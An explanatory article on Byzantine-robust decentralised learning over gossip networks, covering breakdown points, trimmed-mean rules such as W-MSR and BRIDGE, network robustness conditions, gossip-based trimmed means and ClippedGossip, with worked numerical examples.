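# Byzantine-robust decentralised learning over gossip networks and breakdown points

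## Peer-to-peer training, misbehaving devices and the breakdown point

Decentralised learning trains one machine-learning model on many devices without a central server. Each device keeps its own data and its own copy of the model, which is a long list of numbers called parameters. The devices reach a common model by gossip, which means that they repeatedly send their copies to the devices they are linked to, called neighbours, and average the copies they receive. The method suits sensor networks, where a device can reach only others close by, and it removes the server as a single point of failure. However, no single party then sees every contribution. A device with faulty software, corrupted data or a hostile operator can send its neighbours anything, and they pass the effect on at the next exchange. Researchers call such a device Byzantine, after a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport and colleagues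 about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. A device that follows the protocol is called honest. Researchers in Byzantine-robust decentralised learning look for ways of combining models that let training succeed when some neighbours are Byzantine, and for the point at which no way of combining them can help.

### One round of training

The standard training method is decentralised stochastic gradient descent. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2025), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, analyse a version in which every honest device goes through the same steps in each round:

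1. It draws a random batch of its own examples and computes the gradient g, the direction in which its loss (the measure of its errors) rises fastest.
2. It updates its momentum m, a running average of past gradients: m ← βm + (1 − β)g, with β between 0 and 1.
3. It moves its model a small step against the momentum.
4. It sends the moved model to its neighbours and receives theirs.
5. It replaces its model with a combination of its own and the ones it received.

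In the basic method, step 5 is a weighted average. Most defences keep the first four steps and replace that average with a different formula, called an aggregation rule. The aim is a model with the lowest average loss over the honest devices only, since a Byzantine device may hold no real data.

Gradients from small batches are noisy, and when honest messages scatter widely, a hostile one can go unnoticed among them and push the model slightly in the same direction every round. Momentum reduces this scatter by averaging gradients over time. If the noise is independent from one batch to the next, its variance in the momentum settles at (1 − β)/(1 + β) of its variance in a single gradient, which is about one nineteenth for β = 0.9. He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, found that local momentum also improves the proven speed of decentralised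 training when every device is honest.

### Gossip, the Laplacian and bottlenecks

The averaging step has a simple form. Give each link between devices i and j a weight wᵢⱼ, and let η be a step size. Device i then updates its model xᵢ by

xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) − η Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (xᵢ(t) − xⱼ(t)).

In plain gossip, each device moves its model towards each neighbour's in proportion to the difference between them. If X is the matrix with one device's model in each row, the whole network's update is X(t+1) = X(t) − ηWX(t), where η is the step size and W is the network's Laplacian. The entry of W for a pair of linked devices is −wᵢⱼ, where wᵢⱼ is the weight on their link. Each diagonal entry is the sum of the weights on that device's links, and all other entries are zero. Every row of W sums to zero, so the models stop changing once all devices agree. Every column also sums to zero, so the average of the models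 stays constant. Plain gossip therefore converges to the average of the starting models, provided the network is connected and η is small enough.

How fast gossip converges depends on the Laplacian's eigenvalues. The smallest is always zero, and the second-smallest, μ₂, is called the algebraic connectivity. If the step size η is at most one over the largest eigenvalue, the squared distance from the average shrinks at least by the factor 1 − ημ₂ in each round. With unit weights, a complete graph of m devices (every device linked to every other) has μ₂ and its largest eigenvalue both equal to m, so a single round with η = 1/m reaches the average exactly. A ring of ten devices has μ₂ = 2 − 2cos 36°, about 0.38, and a largest eigenvalue of 4. The factor is then about 0.90 per round, which guarantees a hundredfold reduction of the squared distance only after 46 rounds. Convergence is slow on a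 ring because gossip corrects only differences between neighbours, and values on opposite sides can be far apart while each device differs little from the two next to it. The same happens when a single link joins two dense clusters. A small μ₂ indicates this kind of bottleneck.

Some papers instead write the update as xᵢ ← Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ, with weights that sum to one and include a weight for the device's own model. The natural measure is then the spectral gap, which is one minus the second-largest absolute eigenvalue of this averaging matrix. This is how He and colleagues use the term, and each round of plain gossip multiplies the devices' distance from their average by at most one minus the spectral gap. Gaucher and colleagues give the same name to μ₂ divided by the largest Laplacian eigenvalue, for which "eigenvalue ratio" is a safer term. On the ring of ten, with equal weight on a device and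 its two neighbours, the spectral gap is about 0.13 and the eigenvalue ratio about 0.10. The two quantities are not interchangeable, so comparing formulas from the two papers requires checking which one each formula uses.

### One device against plain averaging

In a simple example, five devices are all linked to each other and the model is a single number. Four honest devices hold 1, 2, 3 and 4, with a mean of 2.5. The fifth is Byzantine and sends 100 in every round. Each honest device averages all five values, which is the gossip update on a complete graph with η = 1/5. After one round the honest devices all hold 22, after two 37.6, and after three 50.08. Their distance to 100 shrinks by a fifth each round, so their values tend to 100 regardless of their original mean. Plain gossip brings all the devices to agreement, and because the Byzantine device never changes its value, the honest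 devices can agree with it only at 100.

After the first round the honest devices agree perfectly, so a consensus check would pass even though their mean squared distance from 2.5 has risen from 1.25 to 380.25. Sending 100 is a crude attack. A Byzantine device that knows the honest values sum to 10 can move every honest device to any number v in one round by sending 5v − 10. In a sparse network, the damage also reaches devices with no link to the Byzantine one, because their honest neighbours pass it on.

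Averaging numbers is the special case of training in which each device's loss is the squared distance to its own starting value. Gaucher and colleagues build their theory on this case because they think it keeps most of the difficulty caused by Byzantine devices while allowing strong proofs. They then extend the results to training.

### What a Byzantine device may do

The usual threat model deliberately gives the attacker broad powers. Byzantine devices know the algorithm, the data and the current models of all honest devices. They can collude and send any values, and honest devices do not know which of their neighbours are Byzantine. In He and colleagues' formulation, Byzantine devices cannot change an honest device's stored model or tamper with messages between two honest devices. The network also runs in synchronised rounds. He and colleagues treat Sybil attacks, in which one attacker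 invents many fake devices, as a separate problem. This exclusion matters because an attacker who could create neighbours at will could surround any honest device.

A Byzantine device can also send a different value to each neighbour. *Model-Consistent Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Federated Learning for Collaborative Missions* (2026) calls this equivocation and includes it in tests with 4 to 13 devices, up to about a third of them Byzantine. In the five-device example, suppose the fifth device sends 100 to the holders of 1 and 2, and −100 to the holders of 3 and 4. After one round, the first pair holds 22 and the second pair −18. The honest mean moves only from 2.5 to 2, but the two pairs are now 40 apart and remain so for as long as the device keeps sending these values. When every device can communicate with every other, secure broadcast protocols can ensure that they all receive the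 same message. He and colleagues treat such protocols as unavailable on a sparse network, where an honest device receives messages only from its neighbours.

### Why weight counts more than numbers

A Byzantine device can use each of its links separately, so the links matter more than the number of Byzantine devices. The Byzantine weight of an honest device is the total weight on its links to Byzantine neighbours, and b is the largest Byzantine weight of any honest device. If every link has weight 1, b is the largest number of Byzantine neighbours that any honest device has.

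Suppose twenty honest devices form a network, and one Byzantine device has a link to each of them. Less than 5 per cent of all devices are Byzantine, and b = 1. Now suppose the Byzantine device is replaced by a cluster of twenty, with a single link to the honest network. Half of all devices are Byzantine, but b is still 1. The first case is, if anything, more dangerous, because every honest device receives false values directly. He et al. conclude that the overall share of Byzantine devices is irrelevant in a decentralised network. They suspect that an average of the Byzantine weights could eventually replace the maximum in their theory, which would distinguish these two networks.

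Training also depends on the honest subgraph, the network that remains once the Byzantine devices and their links are removed, because honest information has to travel through it. If it splits into separate pieces, no algorithm can train reliably on everyone's data, so He and colleagues assume that it is connected. Whether it stays connected can depend on where the Byzantine devices are. Removing one device from the ring of ten leaves a chain of nine and lowers μ₂ from 0.38 to about 0.12. Removing a second device that is not next to the first breaks the chain, and μ₂ drops to zero. *FedSharp* (2026) presents a defence for a ring of devices with noisy channels. It places the Byzantine devices at random and lets every device send its model to several successors instead of one, so that messages can bypass a Byzantine neighbour.

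Doubling all link weights doubles both b and μ₂, so only the size of b relative to μ₂ of the honest subgraph matters in the Laplacian form. On a complete graph with unit weights, this compares the number of Byzantine devices (b) with the number of honest ones (μ₂).

Somebody has to set the weights, and without a server the devices must do it among themselves, with Byzantine devices taking part. A common answer is the Metropolis-Hastings rule. Each device tells its neighbours how many neighbours it has. If that number is dᵢ for device i and dⱼ for device j, both give the link between them the weight

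wᵢⱼ = 1 / (max(dᵢ, dⱼ) + 1),

and each keeps whatever is left over, up to a total of one, for its own model. Both ends of a link use the same weight, which preserves the average. A Byzantine device can gain influence over device i only by understating its own number of neighbours. That pays up to a point: a hub with 19 neighbours should have a weight of 1/20 at a device with four neighbours, and by claiming to have only one it gets 1/5. It cannot get more, because the maximum in the formula then falls back on device i's own count, and 1/(dᵢ + 1) is the ceiling for any single neighbour. Where everyone knows the largest number of neighbours a device can have, as with a Bluetooth device that supports only so many connections, devices can also use one fixed weight for all links, which leaves nothing to lie about. He and colleagues describe both schemes and claim optimality for neither.

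However, a neighbour whose weight is capped can still send arbitrarily large values. The five devices in the example already use Metropolis-Hastings weights of one fifth for each neighbour, but they still end up at 100. One fifth of an arbitrarily large number is also arbitrarily large, so a defence has to limit the values as well.

### The breakdown point

Statisticians faced the same problem with bad measurements. Hampel (1971), in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness*, defined the breakdown point of an estimator for very large samples. Hampel (2005), in *Discussion of “Breakdown and Groups” by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, traces the idea to his 1968 doctoral thesis. The simpler version for a finite sample comes from David Donoho and Peter Huber, whose 1983 chapter Hampel names as a standard reference. Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, state this version as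 the smallest fraction k/n for which replacing k of a sample's n values with arbitrary ones can move the estimate arbitrarily far from its original value.

A single bad value can move the mean arbitrarily far, however large the sample, so the mean's breakdown point is 1/n, or zero in Hampel's large-sample sense. The median's breakdown point is (n + 1)/2, rounded down, then divided by n. With five values, the median withstands two bad ones but not three. The median of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 is 3, still close to most of the values, while the mean is 22.

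If adding c to every value raises an estimator's result by c, that estimator cannot tolerate a larger fraction of corrupted values than the median can. The proof shifts half of a sample's values by a huge distance M, then shifts the whole mixed sample back by M, which restores the first half and displaces the other. Each of the two mixed samples keeps half of the original values, so either could be a corrupted version of the original. Their estimates differ by exactly M, so at least one is M/2 or more away from the original sample's estimate. Impossibility proofs for networks similarly use two situations that look identical to an honest device but require different answers.

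Gossip needs a stricter definition of breakdown than the classical one, which counts a failure only when values can be carried off to infinity. A device that ignores all its neighbours never breaks down in the classical sense, because nothing they send can mislead it, but it also learns nothing from them. Gaucher and colleagues therefore require that, from any starting values, communication brings the honest devices closer on average, in squared distance, to their original mean. An algorithm that achieves this is called error-reducing. Ignoring all neighbours fails this test because it leaves the error unchanged, and plain averaging with a Byzantine neighbour fails it badly. Adapting the definition to the task is consistent with the term's history, since Hampel saw the breakdown point as a flexible tool and held that different needs call for different definitions.

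In work on networks the word covers three quite different findings, and much confusion comes from mixing them up:

- **An algorithm fails.** Someone exhibits an attack that defeats it on a given network. An experiment can establish this. If the attacks in an experiment do not succeed, that shows only that these particular attacks did not.
- **A proof stops.** The theorem behind an algorithm covers Byzantine weights up to some value. Above it the algorithm may go on working or may not; the theorem does not tell.
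- **Every algorithm fails.** A proof shows that no algorithm whatever can give the guarantee beyond some value.

On a fully connected network, Gaucher and colleagues prove the guarantee for their practical rule when the share of Byzantine devices is below one fifth. No algorithm can give the guarantee once the share reaches one third, and whether their rule can give it between those two shares is an open question. According to Gaucher and colleagues, the earlier analysis by Wu and colleagues (2023) requires 8b√h ≤ μ₂, where h is the number of honest devices. With a hundred honest devices, all linked to each other, that condition allows only one Byzantine device, though this does not show that two would defeat the algorithm.

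An impossibility proof for a class of networks may apply to only some of them. For sparse networks, Gaucher and colleagues show that for given values of μ₂ and b beyond the limit, every algorithm fails on at least one network with those values. They point out that a particular network with the same values may tolerate more, and that it might be possible to prove this using a measure other than μ₂.

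### Honest devices that differ

So far we have treated the honest devices as if they held similar data. In practice their data differ. One phone may hold photographs of cats and another photographs of street signs, so each would learn a different model if it trained alone. This difference is called heterogeneity. Analyses usually bound it by assuming that, at any given model, the mean squared distance between the gradients of the honest devices' losses and the average of those gradients is at most a constant, ζ². Momentum averages away batch noise over time, but it does not remove heterogeneity, because a device with unusual data sends unusual models in every round, however much averaging it does locally.

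In the earlier example of five numbers, if the device with 100 is Byzantine, the right answer is 2.5, and the median is close at 3. If that device is honest but has very different data, the right answer is 22, which plain averaging gives exactly, and the median is far off. The messages are the same in both cases, so a defence cannot distinguish them from the messages alone. In a plain-language summary of their work, Gaucher and colleagues describe the idea behind their approach as treating a device's own information as a trustworthy reference and messages that differ too much from it as suspicious. With heterogeneous data, no limit on that difference is safe, because one tight enough to stop an attacker also restricts honest messages that differ.

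He and colleagues showed how much this can reduce accuracy even with no attacker present. They trained a classifier of handwritten digits on two groups of ten devices each, with all devices in a group linked to each other and a single link between the groups. One group had only the digits 0 to 4, the other only 5 to 9. Three existing robust rules reached just 50 per cent accuracy in the first group, about what a model can get if it knows only half of the digits. The one device in that group with a link to the other received a single model from it, and the rules discarded that model because it looked nothing like the nine from the device's own group. When both groups had the same mix of digits, the same rules did well in the first group, since its own data covered all the digits. A sparse network makes heterogeneity worse when similar data cluster together, because the messages that carry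 the most new information arrive alone and look the most suspicious.

Heterogeneity also weakens the guarantees. In the theorem that He and colleagues prove for their method, training ends in a region around a good solution, and the size of that region grows in proportion to ζ² and to the Byzantine weight. Longer training does not shrink it. In experiments, researchers usually set the degree of heterogeneity by hand. Gaucher and colleagues, for instance, divide the examples of each class among the devices at random according to a Dirichlet distribution with parameter α. A small α gives a few devices most of a class, while a large α gives all devices a similar mix. A rule's accuracy under attack is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the α, or the split by labels, used in the experiment.

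## Trimmed-mean gossip and robust networks

The oldest way to limit the values that a Byzantine device can pass on is to ignore the most extreme ones. Danny Dolev and colleagues used this method in 1986 for a problem they called approximate agreement. Every device in a fully connected network starts with a number, and the honest devices must reach values that are within a required distance of each other and within the range of their own starting numbers. In each round, a device sorts the numbers it has received, discards the f highest and the f lowest, and averages a selection of the rest, where f is the maximum number of Byzantine devices it must tolerate. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) describes the mean-subsequence-reduced (MSR) algorithms that grew out of such methods. The best-known MSR algorithm for sparse networks is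 weighted MSR (W-MSR). Heath LeBlanc, Haotian Zhang, Xenofon Koutsoukos and Shreyas Sundaram gave the standard account of it in 2013.

### One step of W-MSR

Each device assumes that at most F of its neighbours are Byzantine. It discards the F highest of the received numbers that are above its own and the F lowest of those below. If there are fewer than F on one side, it discards all of them. It then averages its own number with the rest.

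In the earlier example, four honest devices hold 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a fifth sends 100 to all of them. With F = 1 and equal weights, the first round goes as follows.

| Own value | Received | Discarded | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4, 100 | 100 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1, 3, 4, 100 | 1 and 100 | 3 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 4, 100 | 1 and 100 | 3 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 100 | 1 and 100 | 3 |

In the next round the device at 2.5 moves to 2.875 and the others stay at 3. Its distance from 3 shrinks to a quarter in every round, so all four converge to 3, whereas plain averaging took them to 100. This is still above the honest mean of 2.5, because three of them discarded an honest 1 along with the false 100.

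A false number can survive the trimming, but it cannot lie above every honest number the device considers. To keep it, the device must first have discarded F numbers at least as high. At most F neighbours are Byzantine and one of them sent the survivor, so at least one of the discarded numbers was honest. By the same argument, the survivor cannot lie below every honest number. This gives safety, which means that honest values stay in an interval determined by the honest starting values. *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (2022) defines resilient asymptotic consensus as safety together with agreement, which means that all honest values converge to a single one and which depends on the network.

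### How many links the network needs

Suppose a network has two groups of ten devices. Each device is linked to every other device in its group and to one partner in the other group. The devices in one group all hold 0, and those in the other all hold 1. Each device receives exactly one number that differs from its own and, with F = 1, discards it. The values never change, although no device misbehaves. The network is well connected by the usual standard, since an attacker would have to remove ten devices to split it. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) gives a similar example and concludes that neither many neighbours nor high connectivity guarantees agreement under such rules.

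The property that does guarantee it concerns groups of devices. A set of devices is r-reachable if at least one device in it has at least r neighbours outside the set. A network is r-robust if, for any two non-empty sets with no device in common, at least one of them is r-reachable. In the network above, no device in either group has more than one neighbour outside its group, so the network is only 1-robust. (Gaucher and colleagues use "r-robust" for something unrelated, an algorithm that is error-reducing.)

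If every honest device has at most F Byzantine neighbours, W-MSR reaches agreement on any (2F + 1)-robust network. This much robustness is enough because a device ignores at most 2F neighbours per round. Sundaram and Gharesifard (2016), in *Distributed Optimization Under Adversarial Nodes*, use a lemma that an r-robust network can lose up to r − 1 incoming links at every device and still contain one device from which information can reach all the others. With r = 2F + 1, the lemma allows each device to lose 2F links, which is the most that trimming can remove. A particular network may reach agreement with less robustness, but no lower threshold works for all networks, because for every F there is a 2F-robust network on which W-MSR fails, as the survey of graph-theoretic approaches reports.

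Even a complete graph of n devices is only ⌈n/2⌉-robust, because when two sets split the devices evenly, each device has about n/2 neighbours outside its own set. The guarantee therefore requires at least 4F + 1 devices, and the five-device example is the smallest it covers for F = 1. Other algorithms can rely on connectivity alone, which must exceed 2F, but they typically require every device to have the layout of the whole network. W-MSR uses only the messages from a device's own neighbours, but this requires stricter conditions on the links.

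Checking directly from the definition whether a network of 20 devices meets these demands means going through about 1.7 billion pairs of sets. *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022) raises this problem for teams of mobile robots, whose links change as they move. Even a single check can take too long for them. Where engineers can choose the links, they can start from a layout with known robustness. *Construction of the Sparsest Maximally r-Robust Graphs* (2024) and *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) both show how to reach the highest possible robustness with the fewest links.

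### One false value for all neighbours, or a different one for each

On a shared radio channel, all neighbours hear the same transmission. Control theorists therefore distinguish a malicious device, which can send anything but must send the same thing to every neighbour, from a Byzantine device, which can send each neighbour something different.

Two honest devices hold 0 and 1, the third misbehaves, all three are linked to each other, and F = 1. If the third device is malicious and broadcasts 2, the device at 0 discards the 2 and moves to 0.5, while the device at 1 discards both other numbers and stays. The gap halves in every round. If it broadcasts a number between 0 and 1 instead, both honest devices move towards that number. A Byzantine device, however, can send each honest device that device's own number. Each honest device then receives 0 and 1 and discards the one that differs from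 its own, so neither ever moves. On a complete graph, every algorithm fails when one third of the devices are Byzantine, as they are here.

The condition for malicious devices uses a finer property. A network is (r, s)-robust if, for any two non-empty sets with no device in common, at least one of the following holds:

- every device in one of the two sets has at least r neighbours outside that set;
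- at least s devices, counted over both sets, have at least r neighbours outside their own set.

According to *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017), if the whole network contains at most F malicious devices, W-MSR reaches agreement if and only if the network is (F + 1, F + 1)-robust. The condition is therefore a true breakdown point for the rule, not just a limit of the proof. The three fully linked devices satisfy it for F = 1, which is why broadcasting could not prevent the two honest devices from agreeing.

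With more devices, W-MSR can also withstand a device that sends different messages to different neighbours. Suppose the fifth device again sends 100 to the holders of 1 and 2 and −100 to the other two. Under plain averaging, this kept the two pairs 40 apart. Under W-MSR, the four devices hold 2.5, 3, 2 and 2.5 after one round. After two rounds, the first pair is at 2.67 and the second at 2.33, and from then on the gap shrinks to a third of its size each round. The four devices settle at 2.5, which happens to be the right answer.

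### From agreement to training

Sundaram and Gharesifard adapt W-MSR to training by adding a gradient step. Each device trims and averages as before, then moves against the gradient of its own loss, with step sizes that shrink towards zero but sum to infinity. They analyse only convex losses with a single parameter, and prove that the honest devices' values converge to the range spanned by the minimisers of their individual losses if the network is sufficiently robust. For example, if four honest devices have losses with minimisers at 1, 2, 3 and 4, they end up somewhere between 1 and 4. Their average loss might be lowest at 2.5, but the theorem does not guarantee that they reach that value.

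Sundaram and Gharesifard conclude that no algorithm can both guarantee optimality when there are no attackers and withstand carefully designed attacks. A Byzantine device can invent a loss and otherwise follow the protocol exactly, so that its messages look like those of an honest device with unusual data. An algorithm that always finds the true optimum when every device is honest must therefore give the invented loss the same weight as an honest one. With squared-distance losses, the attacker can then move the result anywhere, as under plain averaging.

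Lili Su and Nitin Vaidya made this trade-off more precise in 2016, also for a single parameter. They settled for minimising a weighted average of the honest losses, with weights that the algorithm cannot fully control. With up to f Byzantine devices, the best possible guarantee is that all but f of the honest devices have a positive weight, and their algorithm achieves this. Up to f honest devices can therefore lose all influence on the result.

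The honest devices may not settle on a fixed value. Trimming changes the weights from round to round, and Byzantine devices can influence which numbers it removes. Sundaram and Gharesifard describe a case in which the weights alternate between two patterns, keeping each for a long time. All devices stay close to each other, but their shared value moves back and forth between the minimisers of two different weighted averages.

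They also show that some networks limit every algorithm. Their argument uses F-local sets, which are sets of devices where every device outside has at most F neighbours inside. If honest devices may have up to F Byzantine neighbours, every device in such a set could be Byzantine, so the others must be able to do without them. If the set is large and its devices are in fact honest, much of the data may go unused. In the network of two groups joined by a single link, each group is an F-local set for F = 1. Finding the largest F-local set in a given network is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for all large networks.

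### BRIDGE: trimming models with many parameters

*BRIDGE* (Fang, Yang and Bajwa, 2019; final version 2022) extended trimming to models with many parameters. Each device receives its neighbours' models, filters them, and takes a gradient step from the result. The main variant, BRIDGE-T, filters with a coordinate-wise trimmed mean. For each parameter, a device discards the F highest and F lowest of its neighbours' values and averages the rest with its own. It may therefore discard one of a neighbour's parameters and keep another. Unlike W-MSR, BRIDGE-T always removes F values at each end, regardless of the device's own value, so each device needs at least 2F + 1 neighbours.

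Three other variants replace this filter. BRIDGE-M takes the median of each parameter and needs neither a value for F nor a minimum number of neighbours. BRIDGE-K uses Krum, which picks the model closest to most of the others, and needs F + 3 neighbours. BRIDGE-B applies Krum repeatedly and then trims, and needs more than max(4F, 3F + 2) neighbours. The convergence proofs cover only BRIDGE-T.

Those proofs assume a form of robust network. If the network loses all its Byzantine devices and then any F of the remaining incoming links to each honest device, it must still contain a group of at least F + 1 devices from which information can spread, whichever links are lost. Fang and colleagues know of no efficient way to check this condition. In their experience, networks with random links often satisfy it when every device has more than 2F neighbours.

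The proofs also assume that all devices draw their data independently from the same distribution. They need this because trimming in effect gives honest devices different weights for each parameter and in each round. If a false value survives trimming, at least one honest value was discarded above it and at least one below it. The false value is therefore a weighted average of two honest values, and the whole update can be rewritten as a weighted average of honest values. When all data come from the same distribution, every honest gradient has the same expected value, so any set of weights gives the right direction on average. When the data differ, each parameter may follow a different mixture of devices, and the result need not minimise any one mixture of their losses.

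Even with identical distributions, uneven weights waste data. If each device has N examples, the final error in the theorem is proportional to √(‖α‖²/N), where α lists these weights, one for each honest device. With r honest devices and equal weights, ‖α‖² is 1/r, and the devices gain the full benefit of each other's data. If one device has all the weight, ‖α‖² is 1, and they do no better than by training alone. BRIDGE-T falls somewhere between these cases under the theorem. The theorem also requires a strongly convex loss, or a starting point close enough to a solution around which the expected loss is bowl-shaped.

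Fang and colleagues tested BRIDGE on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They divided the 60,000 training images among 50 devices, linked each pair with probability 0.5, and let two or four devices send random vectors to all their neighbours. Without Byzantine devices, a linear classifier reached 88 per cent accuracy with plain averaging and with three of the BRIDGE variants, and 84 per cent with BRIDGE-B. A small neural network reached between 92 and 95 per cent. Under attack, plain averaging failed for both models, while all four variants still learned what Fang and colleagues call a relatively good model. ByRDiE, an older method that updates one parameter at a time across the whole network, withstood two Byzantine devices but needed thousands of times as much communication as BRIDGE-T.

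They then tested a case their theory does not cover, giving all the images of each digit to just five devices. With zero or two Byzantine devices, BRIDGE-T performed as well as it had with mixed data, but with four its accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points. In the worst case, all four hold the same digit, so 80 per cent of that digit's images are missing from training. When each device held two digits and each digit was spread over ten devices, the drop in accuracy disappeared.

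These are mild conditions. At most 8 per cent of the devices were Byzantine, and random vectors are easy to trim because they look nothing like a trained model. A device had about 25 neighbours on average and discarded at most eight values per parameter, so it kept most of the honest values. The experiments show that trimming works on dense networks against crude attacks. They do not show how it performs on sparse networks or against an attacker who sends plausible values.

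### The cost of many dimensions

With one parameter, W-MSR keeps every honest device within the range of honest values. The natural extension of that range to several parameters is the convex hull of the honest models, the set of all their weighted averages. Trimming each parameter separately can move a device outside this hull. For example, if three honest models are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the parameters in every weighted average of them add up to 1. Removing the highest and lowest value of each parameter leaves (0, 0, 0), which is outside the hull because its parameters add up to 0.

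Keeping the result within the convex hull of the honest devices' vectors requires more devices as the number of parameters d grows. In 2014, Nitin Vaidya showed that iterative algorithms, in which each device computes its next vector from the current ones, need at least (d + 2)f + 1 devices in total to withstand f Byzantine devices.

A case with two parameters and one Byzantine device shows why the bound requires this many devices. With four devices, one fewer than required, three honest devices hold the corners A, B and C of a triangle, and the Byzantine device sends each honest device a copy of that device's own vector. The device at A receives A, B and C, and any one of the three senders might be Byzantine. Only points on the segment AC are certain to lie in the honest hull if the sender of B is Byzantine, and only points on AB if it is the sender of C. The two segments meet only at A,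 so the device has to keep its vector there. The same reasoning applies to the devices at B and C, so the three vectors never come closer together. In d dimensions the same argument works with d + 1 corners, and for larger f, a group of f devices replaces each device.

A model with a million parameters would thus need more than a million devices to withstand a single Byzantine one. BRIDGE-T avoids this requirement by guaranteeing only that each parameter stays between the lowest and highest honest values of that parameter. The combination of parameters may still be one that no mixture of honest models would produce. Gaucher and colleagues' error-reducing criterion also avoids the requirement, because it measures only the distance from the honest mean and does not involve the number of dimensions.

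### Honest values that look extreme

A trimming rule removes the same number of values whether or not anyone is attacking. Suppose the device with 100 in the five-device example is honest and follows W-MSR like the others. The other four still discard its value and move towards 3. The device with 100 discards the lowest value it receives, averages the rest with its own and moves to 27.25, then to about 9.1, and eventually also to 3, although the true mean is 22. The outcome is the same as when the device was Byzantine, and its data have had no effect on the other four. Trimming fails for the same reason on the two groups that have different digits and a single link between them.

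BRIDGE-T also has a bias unrelated to extreme values, because each device gives equal weight to every value it keeps. Even with F = 0, when devices discard nothing, a starting value's weight in the final agreement is proportional to its device's number of neighbours plus one. A hub with 19 neighbours therefore counts four times as much as a device with four. Plain gossip prevents this with symmetric weights, but robustly averaging neighbours' models loses that symmetry. Gaucher and colleagues make this objection to the whole approach. They argue that on a sparse network it gives a biased estimate of the mean, and that correcting the bias requires further assumptions, such as similar data on all devices.

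### Ranks and trimmed means of the whole network

Some of this damage arises because each device identifies extreme values using only its own neighbourhood. In *Robust Distributed Estimation* (2025), van Elst, Colin and Clémençon instead compute a trimmed mean over the whole network. This means sorting all n values, discarding a share α (the trimming level) at each end and averaging the rest. No device has access to all the values, so each has to find the rank of its own value by gossip.

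The ranking algorithm, GoRank, gives each device a second number to pass around, which starts as a copy of the device's own value. In every step, each device checks whether its own value is larger than the copy it currently holds, and updates a running average of the answers. Two randomly chosen neighbours then swap copies. As the copies move through the network, the running average approaches the share of all values that are smaller than the device's own, which gives its rank. A second algorithm, GoTrim, runs at the same time and computes an ordinary gossip average using only the values of devices whose estimated rank lies in the middle range. A device adds or withdraws its value when its estimated rank enters or leaves that range.

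This works on any connected network, except those whose nodes split into two sets with links only between the sets. In the example where W-MSR stalls, with two groups holding 0 and 1, the trimmed mean of the whole network is 0.5. Bottlenecks slow the computation but do not change the result. For 500 devices, the bound on the expected rank error after a given number of steps is about 240 times as large on a grid as on a complete graph. Van Elst and colleagues corrupted 10 per cent of the values on such a grid by multiplying them by ten, and GoTrim soon came closer to the true trimmed mean than the ordinary mean did. GoTrim also worked on temperature readings from 105 sensors in Basel.

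However, the corrupted devices in this work hold bad data but otherwise follow the protocol. GoTrim depends on this compliance because a device with an extreme value must work out its own rank and withdraw its own contribution, which a Byzantine device would not do. Van Elst and colleagues therefore define the breakdown point differently, as the smallest share of starting values that someone must replace to move a device's current estimate by at least a chosen amount τ. The guaranteed breakdown point can be zero in early rounds, when the rank estimates are still unreliable, and rises towards roughly α as they improve.

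*Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (Le Caillec, van Elst and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to combining rankings of the same options, each held by a different device. One of its methods is the Borda count, which orders the options by average rank. Corrupted inputs cannot push a ranking to infinity, so the paper replaces the single breakdown point with a function. For each δ, the function gives the smallest share of corrupted rankings that can change the order of at least δ pairs of options in the result.

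They prove a lower bound for this function that depends on how close the options' average ranks are. If three options have average ranks of 1.5, 2 and 2.5, the bound guarantees that the Borda order stays the same when fewer than about 5 per cent of the rankings are corrupted. The true figure is at least an eighth, because changing one voter's ranking can alter the difference between two options' ranks by at most 4, and the gap to close is 0.5. The order also withstood far more corruption than the bound guarantees in simulations with 3,000 devices and seven options, where the corrupted devices held the reverse of the correct ranking.

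This breakdown function counts corrupted devices as a share of the whole network, whereas the measure for Byzantine devices is their weight around each honest device. Both are right for their own threat model. If every device follows the averaging protocol, each starting ranking has the same influence on the final average, wherever its device sits. Le Caillec and colleagues suggest that their method also resists devices that inject arbitrary numbers during the averaging, because valid rankings occupy a bounded region. That protection is weak, because a Byzantine device can send the same valid ranking in every round, and plain averaging will then pull every honest device towards it.

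## ClippedGossip: limiting how far a neighbour can pull

A trimming rule either keeps a value or throws it away, so an honest device with unusual data can lose all its influence. Under ClippedGossip, the rule that He and colleagues proposed, a device uses every model it receives but limits how far each one can move it. The device measures each neighbour's model from its own, shortens any difference that is longer than a threshold τᵢ, and adds up the results with the usual weights:

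xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ Clip(xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t), τᵢ).

Clip(z, τ) equals z if the length of z is at most τ, and otherwise equals z scaled down to length τ. The rule treats a model as one vector, whereas BRIDGE-T handles each parameter separately. With a very large threshold, ClippedGossip is plain gossip, and with a threshold of zero, every device trains alone. For any threshold in between, neighbour j can move device i's model by at most Wᵢⱼτᵢ in a round, however extreme its message. The device's Byzantine neighbours together can move it by at most δτᵢ, where δ is the Byzantine weight when each device's weights sum to one.

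### Five devices with a fixed threshold

In the earlier example, honest devices hold 1, 2, 3 and 4, a fifth device sends 100, and all weights are one fifth. With τ = 1, the honest devices hold 1.8, 2.4, 3 and 3.6 after one round. Their mean rises from 2.5 to 2.7, but their mean squared distance from 2.5 falls from 1.25 to 0.49. Plain averaging would move all four to 22.

A fixed threshold only delays the failure, though. If the fifth device is Byzantine, it raises the honest mean by another 0.2 each round, and after almost 500 rounds all four honest devices are close to 100. If it is honest and follows the same rule, its value falls by 0.8 per round while the mean of the others rises by 0.2. After about 100 rounds all five agree on 22, the true mean, whereas trimming took them to 3.

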